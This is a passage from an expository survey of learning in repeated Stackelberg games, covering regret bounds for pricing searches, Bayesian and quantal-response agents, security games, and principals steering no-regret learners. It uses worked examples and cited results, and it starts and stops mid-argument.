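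In general, a climb through a range of width Δ has fewer than 1/Δ safe steps, and each loses at most Δ, so together they lose less than 1. The climb also has at most one overshoot, which costs at most 2. Each climb therefore costs at most 3. The widths 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on fall below 1/T after about log₂ log₂ T climbs, so the regret is of order log log T. Adding at most 2 for the first query and 1 for the final rounds gives these limits:

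| Rounds | Most that bisection can lose | Most that cautious search can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 21 | 15 |
| 1 million | 41 | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 81 | 21 |

Bisection finds the unknown value with the fewest queries, but its regret is exponentially worse than that of the cautious search (*Learning in repeated auctions*, 2020).

No method can improve on the order log log T. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) restates Kleinberg and Leighton's proof that, for any pricing method, some buyer's value leads to a regret of at least a constant times log log T. The result carries over to the worked game. A seller whose buyer values the good at s learns the same thing from each price p as the principal does from each query, and loses the same s − p if p is too low. If p is too high, the seller loses s, which is at most 1, while the principal loses at least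 1. The seller could therefore use any method that let the principal beat the limit, and would beat it too.

*Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes* (2018) extends the cautious search to a buyer whose value for an item is a weighted sum of the item's d features, with unknown weights. A different item arrives in each round, and over T rounds the seller's regret is at most of order d⁴ log log(dT). This result still covers only two responses, buying and refusing. In a general Stackelberg game, the principal has to find many boundaries between responses and cannot always tell which side of a boundary brings the larger loss.

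### Exploring first and then committing

Both searches are explore-then-commit methods, in which the principal experiments for a while and then plays one commitment until the end. A longer game normally justifies more exploration, because a small error adds up over many rounds. But if the principal can find the optimum exactly, it can stop exploring once it has found it.

For example, if the principal knows that the agent's gains are whole numbers no larger than 10, nine bisection queries are enough to identify them exactly. In the worked game, these queries produce a regret of 15.5, which doesn't grow in later rounds. The cautious search also identifies the gains exactly, after four overshoots that add 7.7 to its regret.

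The same is true in larger games when the query algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues succeeds, since the number of queries does not depend on T for a fixed failure probability ζ. After a failure, the principal may lose something in every remaining round, so the principal has to make ζ about 1/T to keep the expected loss from failure from growing with T. The number of queries is proportional to log(1/ζ), so the regret then grows with log T. Exploration may also need more rounds than the game has. With ten actions on each side, the factor n²m⁷ in the bound is a billion, and a principal with a thousand rounds would do better to settle for a rough answer.

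### A new agent in every round

Now suppose the agent is drawn anew each round from the two types in the earlier Bayesian example, an early type that switches at p = 1/4 and a late type that switches at p = 3/4. If a fraction q of agents are late, committing to 3/4 earns 2(q − 0.75) more on average than committing to 1/4. The Stackelberg value is now the best average payoff from one fixed commitment, and regret is the shortfall from it.

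The principal therefore has to learn where each type switches and how often each type appears. It can learn a switching point exactly from a finite number of queries if the payoffs have limited bit length. It can only estimate a type's frequency, and when q is near 0.75, the estimate after N observations is typically off by about 0.43/√N.

This changes how regret grows. If q differs from 0.75 by a small amount g, the principal loses 2g in each round that it uses the wrong commitment. It needs on the order of 1/g² rounds to find out which commitment is wrong, and by then it may have lost about 2/g. When g is smaller, the principal loses less per round but takes longer to detect the mistake. In a game of T rounds, the worst case is a g of about 1/√T, which gives a regret of order √T. Regret is higher if the principal does all its exploring in a single block at the start. It then loses an amount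 proportional to N during N rounds of exploration, and up to about T/√N afterward from the remaining error. The best N is therefore of order T^(2/3), and so is the regret. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

What the principal sees also affects how fast it learns. Under type feedback, it sees the agent's type at the end of each round, so it can estimate q while playing any commitment. Under action feedback, it sees only the action. Both types play Right at p = 1/4, so a principal that keeps committing to 1/4 learns nothing more about q. To keep learning, it must sometimes commit to a p between 1/4 and 3/4, even if it believes that 1/4 is best.

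### Types whose utilities the principal knows

In *Commitment Without Regrets* (2015), Balcan, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia assume that the principal knows every type's utility function, but that an adversary chooses the sequence of types instead of chance. The principal therefore has no fixed type frequencies to estimate, so the benchmark is the single commitment that would have earned the most against the actual sequence.

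The principal's payoff is linear within each region of commitments where no type changes its action, so the principal only has to consider the corners of these regions (or points very close to them). In the example with two types, 1/4 and 3/4 are the only serious candidates. The principal gives each candidate a weight that grows with its past performance and chooses at random in proportion to the weights. It randomizes because an adversary who could predict each commitment could choose the worst type for it. According to *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, this line of work achieves regret of √T times a polynomial in the number of types.

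*Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games* again assumes random types, but the principal faces several agents at once. Each agent's utility depends only on its own action, its own type and what the principal does. With f agents and K types, there are K^f possible combinations of types, or about a million for 20 agents and two types. The bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors. As before, m is the number of actions the principal has, and n is the number each agent has.

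```
type feedback, any distribution      √( min{m, K^f} · T )
type feedback, independent types     √( min{m, f·K} · T )
action feedback                      min{ K^f, √(m · f^m · K^m · n^(2m)) } · √T
no method can beat                   √( min{m, f·K} · T )
```

Under type feedback, the principal plays the commitment that would have earned the most against the types it has seen so far. With three actions, its regret is of order √(3T), however many agents there are. The principal only needs to estimate the average payoff of each commitment. The agents' boundaries divide the space of commitments into relatively few regions, and the payoff is linear within each one, so a moderate sample is enough to estimate the payoffs of all commitments at once. This works even when there are a million type probabilities, which the principal could not estimate from a few thousand rounds.

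Under action feedback, the principal treats each region as one option. All commitments in a region produce the same distribution of actions, so the principal learns about all of them by trying one. In the example with two types, Right is equally common at p = 0.3 and at p = 0.7. In each round, the principal picks the region with the highest optimistic estimate, which includes a larger bonus for regions it has tried less often. The regret still grows with √T, but the factor multiplying √T can be very large. With 20 agents, two types, three principal actions and two agent actions, it is about 3,500. Payoffs in this model lie between 0 and 1, so the bound only becomes informative after about 12 million rounds. It is an open question whether a method exists whose factor is polynomial in all these numbers.

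### Types whose utilities the principal must also learn

A principal with no list of types can still learn from action feedback alone when each type has only one unknown number. In *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018) study a seller whose buyers come from K types. The seller doesn't know the types' values, their frequencies or K itself, and sees only whether each buyer accepts the price. It offers the same price for a block of rounds to estimate the share of buyers who accept. If the share drops noticeably between two prices, some type's value lies between them, and the seller bisects to locate it. It then chooses its price from the values it has found, balancing experiments against earnings.

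The regret is of order √(KT log T), plus a constant that depends on how close together the values are. No method can do much better than √(KT). The worked game with several types has a similar structure because the principal earns p plus twice the share of agents who play Right.

A seller can lose a lot of revenue learning whether a rare type of buyer exists. Suppose half of all buyers value a good at 0.5 and the rest at nothing, so a price of 0.5 earns 0.25 on average. If 1% of buyers, taken from the second half, instead value it at 0.495, a price of 0.495 would earn about 0.2525. The seller can detect these buyers only by charging 0.495, which loses 0.0025 per round if they don't exist. Telling an acceptance rate of 51% from one of 50% takes on the order of 10,000 rounds. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues use a similar example to show that three types are enough to force a regret of order √T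 over T rounds, even when one of the known prices is clearly better than the others.

Bollini and colleagues treat the general case, with any number of actions. Under type feedback, the principal learns which type it faced but not that type's payoffs. Their algorithm works in stages, each with an accuracy ε that is half that of the stage before:

1. The principal plays any commitment it has not ruled out for about 1/ε² rounds and estimates how often each type appears. It ignores types that are too rare to matter at this accuracy.
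2. For each newly found type, it learns the best-response regions with the query algorithm of Bacchiocchi and colleagues. A query means repeating a commitment until that type turns up, which takes up to about 1/ε rounds.
3. It rules out every commitment that is clearly worse than the best one. Those that remain are within 14Kε of the optimum.

Each stage is roughly four times as long as the one before, while the largest possible loss per round is half as large. The regret per stage therefore about doubles, and the last stages account for most of the total. With K types, the total regret is of order K²√T, plus a term that grows with the square of log T. For a fixed number of principal actions, the second term is polynomial in the rest of the game's size. Regret of order √T is unavoidable even when the principal knows every utility function, so not knowing them does not change how regret grows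 with T, though it can add a lot of regret in short games.

Under action feedback, Bollini and colleagues prove a strong negative result. In their construction, the principal has three actions and the agent has four, named A, B, C and Prize. The principal earns 1 if the agent plays Prize and 0 otherwise. The agent is one of three equally likely types. The principal's commitments form a triangle, which a grid divides into 4^B small triangles with sides 2^(−B) times as long as those of the full triangle. All three types play Prize in one of the small triangles and nowhere else, and the principal doesn't know which one.

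Outside that triangle, the principal could tell which way to go from a single type's action. The first type, for example, might play A when the commitment is beyond one side of the triangle, B beyond the second side and C beyond the third. The second and third types use the same three actions with the roles rotated, so exactly one type plays each action wherever the principal commits outside the triangle. The principal therefore sees each action with probability one third and learns nothing about the direction.

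The learner can only try one place after another. A query at a grid point rules out at most six small triangles, because no more than six meet there. With B = 10 there are about a million triangles, so after 43,000 rounds even the best method has a 75% chance of having earned nothing.

This lower bound does not hold under type feedback, because a principal that saw the types could follow the first type's directions and ignore the other two. The bound also does not contradict the result for posted prices, where acceptance becomes less common as the price rises, so the seller always knows that finding more buyers means lowering the price.

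Bollini and colleagues prove that, under action feedback, regret can be exponential in L, the number of bits in the agent's payoffs, over a game of similar length. This is narrower than their conclusion that learning without regret is unattainable, because in their construction a principal with enough rounds would eventually find the triangle and incur no regret afterwards. They state the bound as 2^(2L), or 2⁶⁴ for 32-bit payoffs. But in the proof L is an unspecified constant times B, so the proof as written shows exponential growth but not necessarily with that exponent.

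Type feedback is a strong assumption. A shop may recognize a returning customer, but a police force learns an attacker's type only if it can identify the attacker afterwards. An agent may also hide its type on purpose.

### Whether a better estimate gives a better commitment

A more accurate estimate can lead to a worse commitment because overshooting reduces the principal's payoff so much. In the worked game, a principal that commits to an estimate of 0.51 earns 0.51, while one that commits to an estimate of 0.4 earns 2.4. Knowing the true response map, however, cannot lower the principal's payoff in the standard protocol, because the principal can still choose any commitment it would have made under a mistaken estimate.

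This reasoning can fail within a single game that has several steps. In *When the Correct Model Fails*, Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li (2025) study a principal that announces a plan for all steps, updates its belief about the agent's responses partway through, and announces a new plan for the remaining steps. They prove that holding wrong beliefs can give the principal a lower total cost than holding the true belief throughout.

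In one example, two players push a number towards zero over five steps. Pushing lowers both players' utility, and so does any distance from zero. The principal replans after three steps.

| Principal's cost | True belief | Wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before replanning | 1,443.2 | 1,227.7 |
| After replanning | 50.7 | 162.9 |
| Total | 1,493.9 | 1,390.6 |

The mistaken principal underestimates the agent's cost of pushing. It therefore announces a plan in which it does little of the work, and the agent responds by pushing much harder in the early steps. The principal then replaces the plan. If it had been forced to keep its first plan until the end, the true belief would have given the lowest cost. The principal gains because the agent responds to a promise that the principal doesn't keep. An agent that had been through this before might respond differently.

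Salinas-Rodriguez and colleagues find a similar effect when the principal announces state-dependent rules instead of a fixed plan. The principal chooses each step's rule while taking the later ones as given, so the resulting sequence may not be the best one overall. In their example, a wrong belief reduces the cost from 347.2 to 299.4.

Another set of simulations had two players moving around each other, with 1,000 runs for each setting. The true belief always gave the lowest cost when the agent was indifferent to the principal, but a wrong belief sometimes did when the agent was following or avoiding the principal. Averaged over all runs, the true belief stayed closest to the lowest cost, and wrong beliefs usually led to much higher costs. To benefit from a wrong belief, a principal would need to know in advance which one will help, and the simulations provide no way to tell.

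## Agents who sometimes choose the worse action

Most of the methods so far need an agent that picks the better action even when the difference is tiny. But people such as shoppers or poachers may misjudge what an option is worth, and they are more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in value. A principal facing such an agent learns little from any single response, since it may be a mistake. Over many rounds, however, the principal can learn more than it could from an agent that never errs, because an agent that errs does so less often when the mistake would lose it more utility.

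The usual model of these mistakes is quantal response, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995. The earlier example of noisy choices set its parameter λ to 1. In general, the agent plays action j with probability

```
exp(λ · u_j) / Σₖ exp(λ · u_k)

u_j   the agent's expected utility from action j, given the commitment
λ     how reliably the agent picks better actions
```

If λ is zero, the agent picks at random. As λ grows, its behaviour approaches exact best response. An agent behaves exactly this way if it misjudges each action's utility by a separate random amount, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and then picks the action that looks best.

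### Reading payoff differences from frequencies

Suppose λ is 8 in the worked game and the principal knows this. At p = 0.4, Right gives the agent 0.6 and Left gives it 0.4. An exact agent would always play Right there, so the principal would learn only that Right is better. The erring agent plays Right in about 83% of rounds, and the principal can work backwards from this share to the size of the difference:

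```
ln( share of Right / share of Left )  =  λ · (u_Right − u_Left)

ln( 0.832 / 0.168 )  =  1.6  =  8 · 0.2
```

The left-hand side is the log-odds of Right. After 1,000 rounds at p = 0.4, the principal's estimate of the difference is typically off by about 0.01.

One difference is not enough to find both a, the agent's gain from Left under Up, and b, its gain from Right under Down. At p = 0.6 the agent plays Right in about 17% of rounds, which gives a difference of −0.2 and a second equation:

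```
0.6b − 0.4a =  0.2
0.4b − 0.6a = −0.2        which gives a = 1 and b = 1
```

With 1,000 rounds at each commitment, the estimates of a and b are typically off by about 0.04, and the estimated switching point by about 0.004. Bisection against an exact agent locates the switching point in far fewer rounds, but it never finds a and b separately.

The principal also learns about actions that are never best responses. In the game with Rare and Usual, an agent with λ = 8 plays Rare in 31% of rounds, so the principal can infer that Rare gives the agent 0.1 less utility than Usual. Against this agent, Top gives the principal a utility of about 32 per round, and Bottom gives about −30.

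Mistakes can even reveal the ratio of s to t in the game with Left, Middle and Right, where an exact agent always plays Middle at p = 1/2. With λ = 1, an agent that makes mistakes plays Left and Right equally often at p = 1/2 if s and t are both 1. If s is 3 and t is still 1, it plays Right about seven times as often as Left.

### One commitment for each of the principal's actions

Wu and colleagues prove that this works in any game. If the principal could see the agent's exact response probabilities, it would need only m commitments, where m is the number of actions the principal has. The commitments must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. In the worked game, any two different values of p meet this condition.

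The number of commitments the principal needs does not depend on n, the number of agent actions. Each commitment gives n − 1 differences between the agent's expected utilities, so m commitments give m(n − 1) differences. The principal needs exactly that many to fill in the agent's payoff table, apart from the row shifts, which the principal cannot learn from any response.

In practice, the principal sees one action per round and has to estimate the probabilities from frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ, it can then estimate the table with an average error of about ε/λ per entry, ignoring row shifts, in a number of rounds of the order of

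```
m · log(mn/δ) / (ρ · ε²)

ρ   the smallest probability with which the agent plays any action
    at the commitments the principal uses
```

The principal takes the logarithm of each probability, so it has to estimate each one to within a small percentage of its true value. Rare actions therefore take the most rounds to estimate, which is why ρ is in the denominator.

Unlike the bounds for exact agents, this bound has no term that grows exponentially with the number of actions, partly because an agent that makes mistakes poses a different problem. In the construction with 20 principal actions and N = 100, an exact agent plays the hidden action only near one particular corner out of 184,756. An agent with λ = 8 makes mistakes and plays it in about 6% of rounds even when the principal mixes evenly over all its actions, so the principal soon discovers the action and can easily find the corner.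 But the agent also plays the action in only about 6% of rounds at that corner, so the principal gains little by finding it.

### How rare the worse action is

Wu and colleagues estimate that ρ is around 1/n for typical agents, and in their randomly generated games 1/ρ grew roughly in proportion to n. But ρ can be much smaller. At p = 1 in the worked game, Left is better than Right by 1, and an agent with λ = 8 plays Right about once in 3,000 rounds. After 1,000 rounds, there is about a 70% chance that the principal hasn't seen Right, in which case the log-odds formula would give an infinite payoff difference.

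With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the experiments with people that Wu and colleagues cite give λ = 7.6 in two cases and a range from 4 to 16 in others. This range makes a great difference to how often the worse action appears:

| λ | Share of Right at p = 0.4 | Right at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | once in 56 rounds |
| 7.6 | 82% | once in 2,000 rounds |
| 8 | 83% | once in 3,000 rounds |
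| 16 | 96% | once in 9 million rounds |

The number of rounds can therefore grow exponentially with λ, even though it doesn't grow exponentially with the number of actions.

The principal can reduce this problem by using commitments at which the agent is less sure what to do. With 1,000 rounds each at 0.4 and 0.6, it can estimate a and b as accurately as with about 32,000 rounds each of Up and Down alone. But commitments that are too similar magnify errors. To find a, the principal doubles the difference measured at 0.4 and subtracts three times the difference measured at 0.6. With commitments at 0.49 and 0.51, both multipliers would be about 25.

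Wu and colleagues' method, PURE, avoids this magnification by using only the m pure commitments. They also favor pure commitments because people may misperceive the odds of a mixture, and a platform or government may not be able to change its prices or policies often. For agents who seldom err, they add a variant, PURE-Exp. If the responses to a pure commitment concentrate on one action, PURE-Exp replaces that commitment with an even mix of it and a random one.

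### Tests on simulated games

Wu and colleagues tested these methods on simulated games because real attacker data are proprietary and a fixed dataset cannot show how an agent would respond to new queries. By default, they gave each side ten actions, set λ to 8, and averaged results over five random games. The agent's payoffs were mostly random, but each principal action added a bonus to a different agent action.

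With ten million rounds, PURE's error grew roughly linearly with the number of actions on either side. Wu and colleagues say that their theorem predicts linear growth in m, but for a fixed number of rounds the bound implies growth with √m. The method worked for every λ from 0.5 to 16. The error fell more slowly when λ was low and varied more in the early rounds when λ was high. Larger bonuses made the agent err less often and slowed the learning.

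PURE estimated the payoffs much better than a method that spread the same number of rounds over 100 to 10,000 random commitments, especially when λ was low. PURE-Exp did better than PURE when λ was higher and agents chose the better action more reliably, but it also did worse as λ rose further.

Ten million rounds means a million for each pure commitment. An online shop might see that many customers, but a ranger patrol will never meet that many poachers. The simulated agents also followed the quantal response formula, and the methods received the agents' λ as an input, so these tests cannot show how well the methods work when the formula or λ is wrong.

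### From an estimated table to a commitment

An estimate of the agent's payoffs is useful only if it leads to a good commitment. Wu and colleagues connect the two through the inducibility gap. For each agent action, they find the commitment that makes that action better for the agent than every other action by the largest margin. The inducibility gap is the smallest of these margins.

In the worked game the gap is 1, because Down makes Right better by 1 and Up makes Left better by 1. When the agent also has the action Safe, which gives it 0.505, the gap falls to 0.005. In the game with Rare and Usual the gap is −0.1, because Rare is never better than Usual.

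Suppose the errors in the estimated table add up to at most ε, ignoring row shifts, and the gap σ is more than 5ε. The principal computes the optimal commitment for the estimated table and mixes it with the commitment that makes the same agent action best by a margin of σ, giving the second commitment a weight of 3ε/σ. The agent then prefers the intended action by enough that the estimation errors cannot change its response. If the principal's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the principal loses at most 6ε/(σ − 2ε) compared with the Stackelberg value.

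With ε = 0.01 in the worked game, the principal would combine 97% of the even mixture with 3% of Down, which gives p = 0.485. Right is then better for the agent by 0.03, so an exact agent plays it and the principal earns 2.485.

The condition on the total error is strict, and using the bound on the average error to meet it would multiply the number of rounds by (mn/λ)², or about 156 with ten actions on each side and λ = 8. This factor looks avoidable because, when the principal uses pure commitments, the proof limits the error in each entry of the table, and the argument about best responses needs only that.

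A bigger difficulty is that this guarantee is about an exact agent, while the principal has learned the payoffs from an agent that errs. At p = 0.485, an agent with λ = 8 plays Right in only 56% of rounds, and the principal earns 1.60. It should instead maximize p plus twice the share of rounds in which the agent plays Right:

| p | Share of Right | Principal earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% | 2.00 |
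| 0.29 | 97% | 2.22 |
| 0.4 | 83% | 2.06 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 0.94 |

The best commitment is about 0.29, far from the switching point. The principal's payoff doesn't drop suddenly near it, so being off by 0.01 in either direction loses less than 0.001 per round. The principal needs a less precise estimate than it would against an exact agent, although its best possible payoff is lower. Wu and colleagues leave computing such commitments in larger games to other work.

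### Three commitments in a security game

If the principal knows the form of the agent's utility, it may need far fewer than m commitments. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) shows that in a security game, the principal can learn the behaviour of an attacker who sometimes errs from its responses to only three commitments.

When the attacker's utility is linear in coverage, counting the unknowns explains why three commitments are needed. Each target has two unknowns, its value when unguarded and the rate at which the attacker's utility falls as coverage rises. With n targets that makes 2n unknowns, or 2n − 1 after removing a shift common to all targets. Each commitment gives n − 1 log-odds, so two commitments give 2n − 2 numbers, one too few. Three commitments are enough if their coverages differ in suitable ways.

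Take the game of Blum and colleagues with two targets, worth 0.5 and 1 to the attacker when unguarded and nothing when guarded. Suppose the attacker has λ = 8 and the principal tries three commitments, leaving its guard idle part of the time in the first two:

| Coverage of target 1 | Coverage of target 2 | Attacks on target 2 | Advantage of target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 83% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 92% | 0.3 |
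| 0.4 | 0.6 | 69% | 0.1 |

Between the first two rows, an extra 0.2 of coverage on target 1 makes target 2 relatively better by 0.1, so the value of target 1 falls by 0.5 per unit of coverage. The last two rows likewise show that the value of target 2 falls by 1 per unit. The principal can then calculate that target 2 would be worth 0.5 more than target 1 if both were unguarded.

Haghtalab and colleagues object that algorithms which gather their own data online are likely to play very poor strategies while they learn. A principal that needs only three commitments may find them in its past records. Haghtalab and colleagues tested their approach on real and synthetic data.

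According to the survey *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016), their result assumes that the attacker does not adapt to earlier rounds and attacks every target with at least a minimum probability. This minimum may shrink only polynomially as the number of targets grows. A poacher who avoids places where rangers once caught him violates the first assumption, and an attacker who almost never chooses a poor target violates the second.

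### When the principal doesn't know λ

All these calculations divide the log-odds by λ, which measures how careful the agent is. A principal that doesn't know λ can learn only the product of λ and the payoff differences, so it can't infer the scale of the agent's utility from how often the agent makes mistakes. An agent with gains (1, 1) and λ = 8, for example, responds to every commitment exactly like an agent with gains (2, 2) and λ = 4, or (0.5, 0.5) and λ = 16.

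This doesn't affect the choice of a commitment against the same agent, because the agent's response probabilities depend only on the product. The principal can still learn the relative sizes of the payoff differences, such as the ratio of s to t. But it cannot tell an agent that cares little about the outcome from one that cares a lot and chooses carelessly. If the agent became more careful, perhaps because the stakes rose, the principal would need to know the ratio of the new λ to the old one to predict how the agent's behaviour would change.

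The quantal response formula may also be wrong. Suppose the agent in the worked game plays the better action in 90% of rounds, however large or small the difference in payoffs. A principal that tries p = 0.4 and p = 0.7 sees Right in 90% and 10% of rounds. Under the formula, the log-odds of Right fall linearly in p, so the principal places the switching point midway, at 0.55, instead of at 0.5. The principal can't detect this error from two commitments, because some payoff table fits any two shares perfectly. A third commitment would expose it. For example, at p = 0.55 the principal would expect Right in half of the rounds but see it in only 10%.

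Differences between people can also look like mistakes. If 83% of shoppers always play Right at p = 0.4 and the rest always play Left, the principal sees the same share of Right responses as from a single agent with λ = 8. This matters for PURE, which Wu and colleagues recommend partly because the principal can apply it to a whole population's responses.

The principal could drop the formula and learn the response probabilities directly. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) does this with a much broader class of response functions. According to Wu and colleagues, the number of observations needed grows exponentially with the number of actions.

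Another option is to choose a commitment that does reasonably well whatever mistakes the agent makes. One such robust method, MATCH, had beaten the leading model-based method even with plenty of data. *Analyzing the effectiveness of adversary modeling in security games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) responds with a better model of how attackers weigh coverage, rewards and penalties, which outperformed MATCH in the paper's experiments. These results suggest that modeling the agent's mistakes can help, though a poor model may be worse than using none.

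### Choosing the most informative commitments

A commitment near the switching point gives the most precise estimate of the log-odds, but two commitments close together barely separate a from b. With λ = 8 in the worked game, dividing the rounds equally between p = 0.40 and p = 0.60 minimizes the joint uncertainty about a and b. The principal cannot calculate this pair in advance, however, because it depends on a and b.

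In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025), the principal therefore re-estimates the parameters of the agent's utility after each round, using the values that make all the responses so far most likely. It then picks the commitment that would be most informative if these estimates were correct. The paper measures informativeness by Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the parameters would noticeably change the response probabilities.

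They prove that the estimates converge to the true parameters, but they assume that each commitment on its own can distinguish the true parameters from all others. The worked game with two unknown gains violates this assumption. At p = 0.4, an agent with gains (1, 1) and one with gains (2.5, 2) both prefer Right by 0.2, so that commitment cannot distinguish them. Where the assumption does hold, the principal would eventually learn the parameters from any sequence of commitments, so choosing commitments carefully only speeds up learning.

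Their simulations agree with this. The agent had a quadratic cost function with three unknown parameters, and both sides chose pairs of numbers rather than from a short list of actions. Over 20 rounds, the informative commitments gave more precise estimates than random ones. In a second experiment, the principal also considered its own costs. It minimized its expected cost minus a bonus for information that shrank to zero over time. In 300 runs of 100 rounds, its commitments were closer to the optimum early on than those of a principal that never explored, but later the two did about equally well. How fast the method learns in a finite number of rounds remains an open question.

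In *Strategic Inference in Stackelberg Games*, Hu, Ralston and colleagues (2025) study how much a principal sacrifices to obtain information. The principal moves along a path. After seeing the whole path, the agent tries to follow a copy of it scaled by a hidden number M. If the principal stays near zero, the agent does much the same for every M, so the principal must move away from zero to learn anything. But the principal also wants to stay close to a target path of its own.

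In simulations where M was 1, Hu and colleagues varied the weight the principal gave to its target path relative to information. As this relative weight rose from 0.5 to 100, the Fisher information fell from 0.146 to 0.001. The variance of the principal's estimate is at least the reciprocal of the Fisher information, so the typical error is at least 2.6 at the lowest weight and 32 at the highest. Even a principal that strongly favours information learns very little about M from one episode. To reduce the typical error to 0.1, it would have to combine at least about 700 episodes at the lowest weight and 100,000 at the highest.

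The agent in this model randomizes its actions to hide M, but because time is continuous, the random choices average out and the agent's path is the same however much it randomizes. Outside disturbances do affect the path. Their size doesn't depend on what the agent wants, unlike the size of a quantal responder's mistakes, so they only make M harder to estimate.

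## Agents who are themselves learning

The agents in the earlier sections know their own payoffs and see the principal's commitment before they respond. Many real agents have to learn one or both. A driver finds out how slow a road is only by using it, and a bidder in an online auction may have to guess the seller's rules from past auctions. Such an agent adapts to its experience, so its response in one round depends on what the principal did in earlier rounds.

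Yu and Chen (2024), in *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study an agent that sees the principal's action but doesn't know its own payoffs. The principal plays a pure strategy each round, and both players receive noisy payoffs. For each principal action, the agent keeps an optimistic estimate of each response's payoff and plays the response with the highest estimate. Over T rounds, the total payoff the agent loses through mistakes grows only with log T, whatever the principal does.

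The principal can do much worse if it uses the same kind of method. Yu and Chen prove that its regret can then grow in proportion to T. In the worked game, for example, an inexperienced agent might respond to Down with Left in the first few rounds. The principal earns 0, turns to Up, and may then try Down too rarely for the agent to learn that Right is the better response to it. Yu and Chen fix this by making the principal explore more. In one version, it picks its action at random in a share of rounds of order T^(−1/3), or about 1% when T is a million. With high probability, the principal then ends up playing the best pure commitment.

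Most work on learning agents instead assumes that both players act at the same time. The agent sees each commitment only after responding, so it has to choose its response based on earlier rounds.

### Regret, swap regret and mean-based rules

An agent's regret is what its best single action would have earned against the principal's actual commitments, minus what the agent earned. A no-regret learner's average regret goes to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the principal does. This limits how badly the agent can do, but only loosely constrains how it chooses its actions.

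A mean-based learner rarely plays an action that would have done clearly worse than another against the past commitments. In round t, if an action's average past payoff is more than μ_t below the best, the agent plays it with probability at most μ_t, and μ_t shrinks towards zero. Fictitious play is the case where μ_t is always zero, so the agent best-responds to the average of all past commitments. Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, and it makes the probability of an action grow exponentially with its total past payoff.

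With suitable step sizes, multiplicative weights is also a no-regret rule, but fictitious play is not. Suppose the principal in the worked game plays Up whenever the average of p is below 1/2 and Down whenever it is above. A fictitious-play agent then plays Right against Up and Left against Down, and earns nothing. Playing either action in every round would have earned it about 1/2 per round.

Swap regret is a stricter measure. It asks how much more the agent would have earned by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it played the first, and adds up the best replacements for all its actions. An agent can have no regret and still have a lot of swap regret. Take the earlier agent with three actions, with s and t both equal to 1, which plays Right when p is below 1/4, Left when p is above 3/4 and Middle in between. Suppose the principal earns 2 from Down and Right, 3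 from Up and Middle, and nothing otherwise. Its best fixed commitment is p = 3/4, which earns 2.25 per round. Against fictitious play, it can do better over 1,200 rounds:

| Rounds | Principal plays | Average of p | Agent plays | Principal earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Down | 0 | Right | 2 |
| 100 | Up | 0 to 1/4 | Right | 0 |
| 800 | Up | 1/4 to 3/4 | Middle | 3 |

The principal earns 3,000 in total, or 2.5 per round. The agent earns 0, and its best single action would also have earned 0, so it has no regret. But it played Middle in 800 rounds in which the principal played Up, and Left would have earned it 1 in each of them, so its swap regret is 800.

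A principal cannot gain this way from an agent with no swap regret. On the rounds where such an agent plays a given action, such as Middle, the average commitment must lie in or very near the region for that action, and no commitment in any region earns more than the Stackelberg value. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved this limit in 2019, as Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang note in *Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (2023).

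### Steering an agent whose payoffs are known

Suppose the principal in the worked game knows the agent's payoffs and commits to p = 1/2 − d in every round. Right is then better for the agent by 2d. If the agent's total regret is at most R, it can play Left at most R/(2d) times, and each time costs the principal 2. Compared with the Stackelberg value, the principal loses at most

```
d · T   +   R / d

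d · T    the cost of staying below 1/2
R / d    the cost of the rounds in which the agent plays Left
```

The sum is smallest, at 2√(RT), when d is √(R/T). Over a million rounds with R = 1,000, the principal stays about 0.03 below the switching point and loses about 0.06 per round. At exactly 1/2, the agent could play Left forever without any regret.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar credit Deng, Schneider and Sivan with proving that, under mild assumptions, a principal that knows the agent's payoffs can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar themselves prove that a loss of order √(RT) is essentially the best possible if the principal knows only a bound on the agent's regret.

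A principal that also knows the agent's learning rule may be able to earn more than the Stackelberg value, as in the game with 1,200 rounds. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, by Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, shows that even with this knowledge, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a total payoff within cT of the best action sequence's, for some fixed constant c > 0, unless P = NP. Earlier work had proved this for agents that use multiplicative weights and principals that play only pure actions. The new proof covers every deterministic mean-based rule whose tolerance for inferior actions shrinks fast enough, and it allows the principal to play mixed strategies.

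The proof builds a game from a network of linked points. Finding the largest set of points with no links between them is known to be hard, even approximately. For each point, the principal has one action that activates it and one that harvests it. Activating a point makes a matching action look better to the agent. Harvesting it earns the principal 1 if the agent plays that matching action, but makes the action look worse in later rounds. If the principal activates two linked points, an alarm action that pays the principal nothing becomes attractive to the agent. The agent never forgets past activations, so a principal that earned a lot would have found a large set of unlinked points.

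The constant c in the proof is at most 1/48 when the principal's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem does not rule out fast methods that lose more than that. The problem does not arise in zero-sum games, where a principal that best-responds to the agent's current probabilities in every round falls short of the best sequence by at most the agent's regret.

### Two games the principal cannot tell apart

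A principal who doesn't know the agent's payoffs sometimes can't achieve even the Stackelberg value. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar prove this with two games that differ only in the agent's payoffs. The principal plays Top or Bottom, and the agent plays Give or Keep. The proof uses a small positive number, here 0.1.

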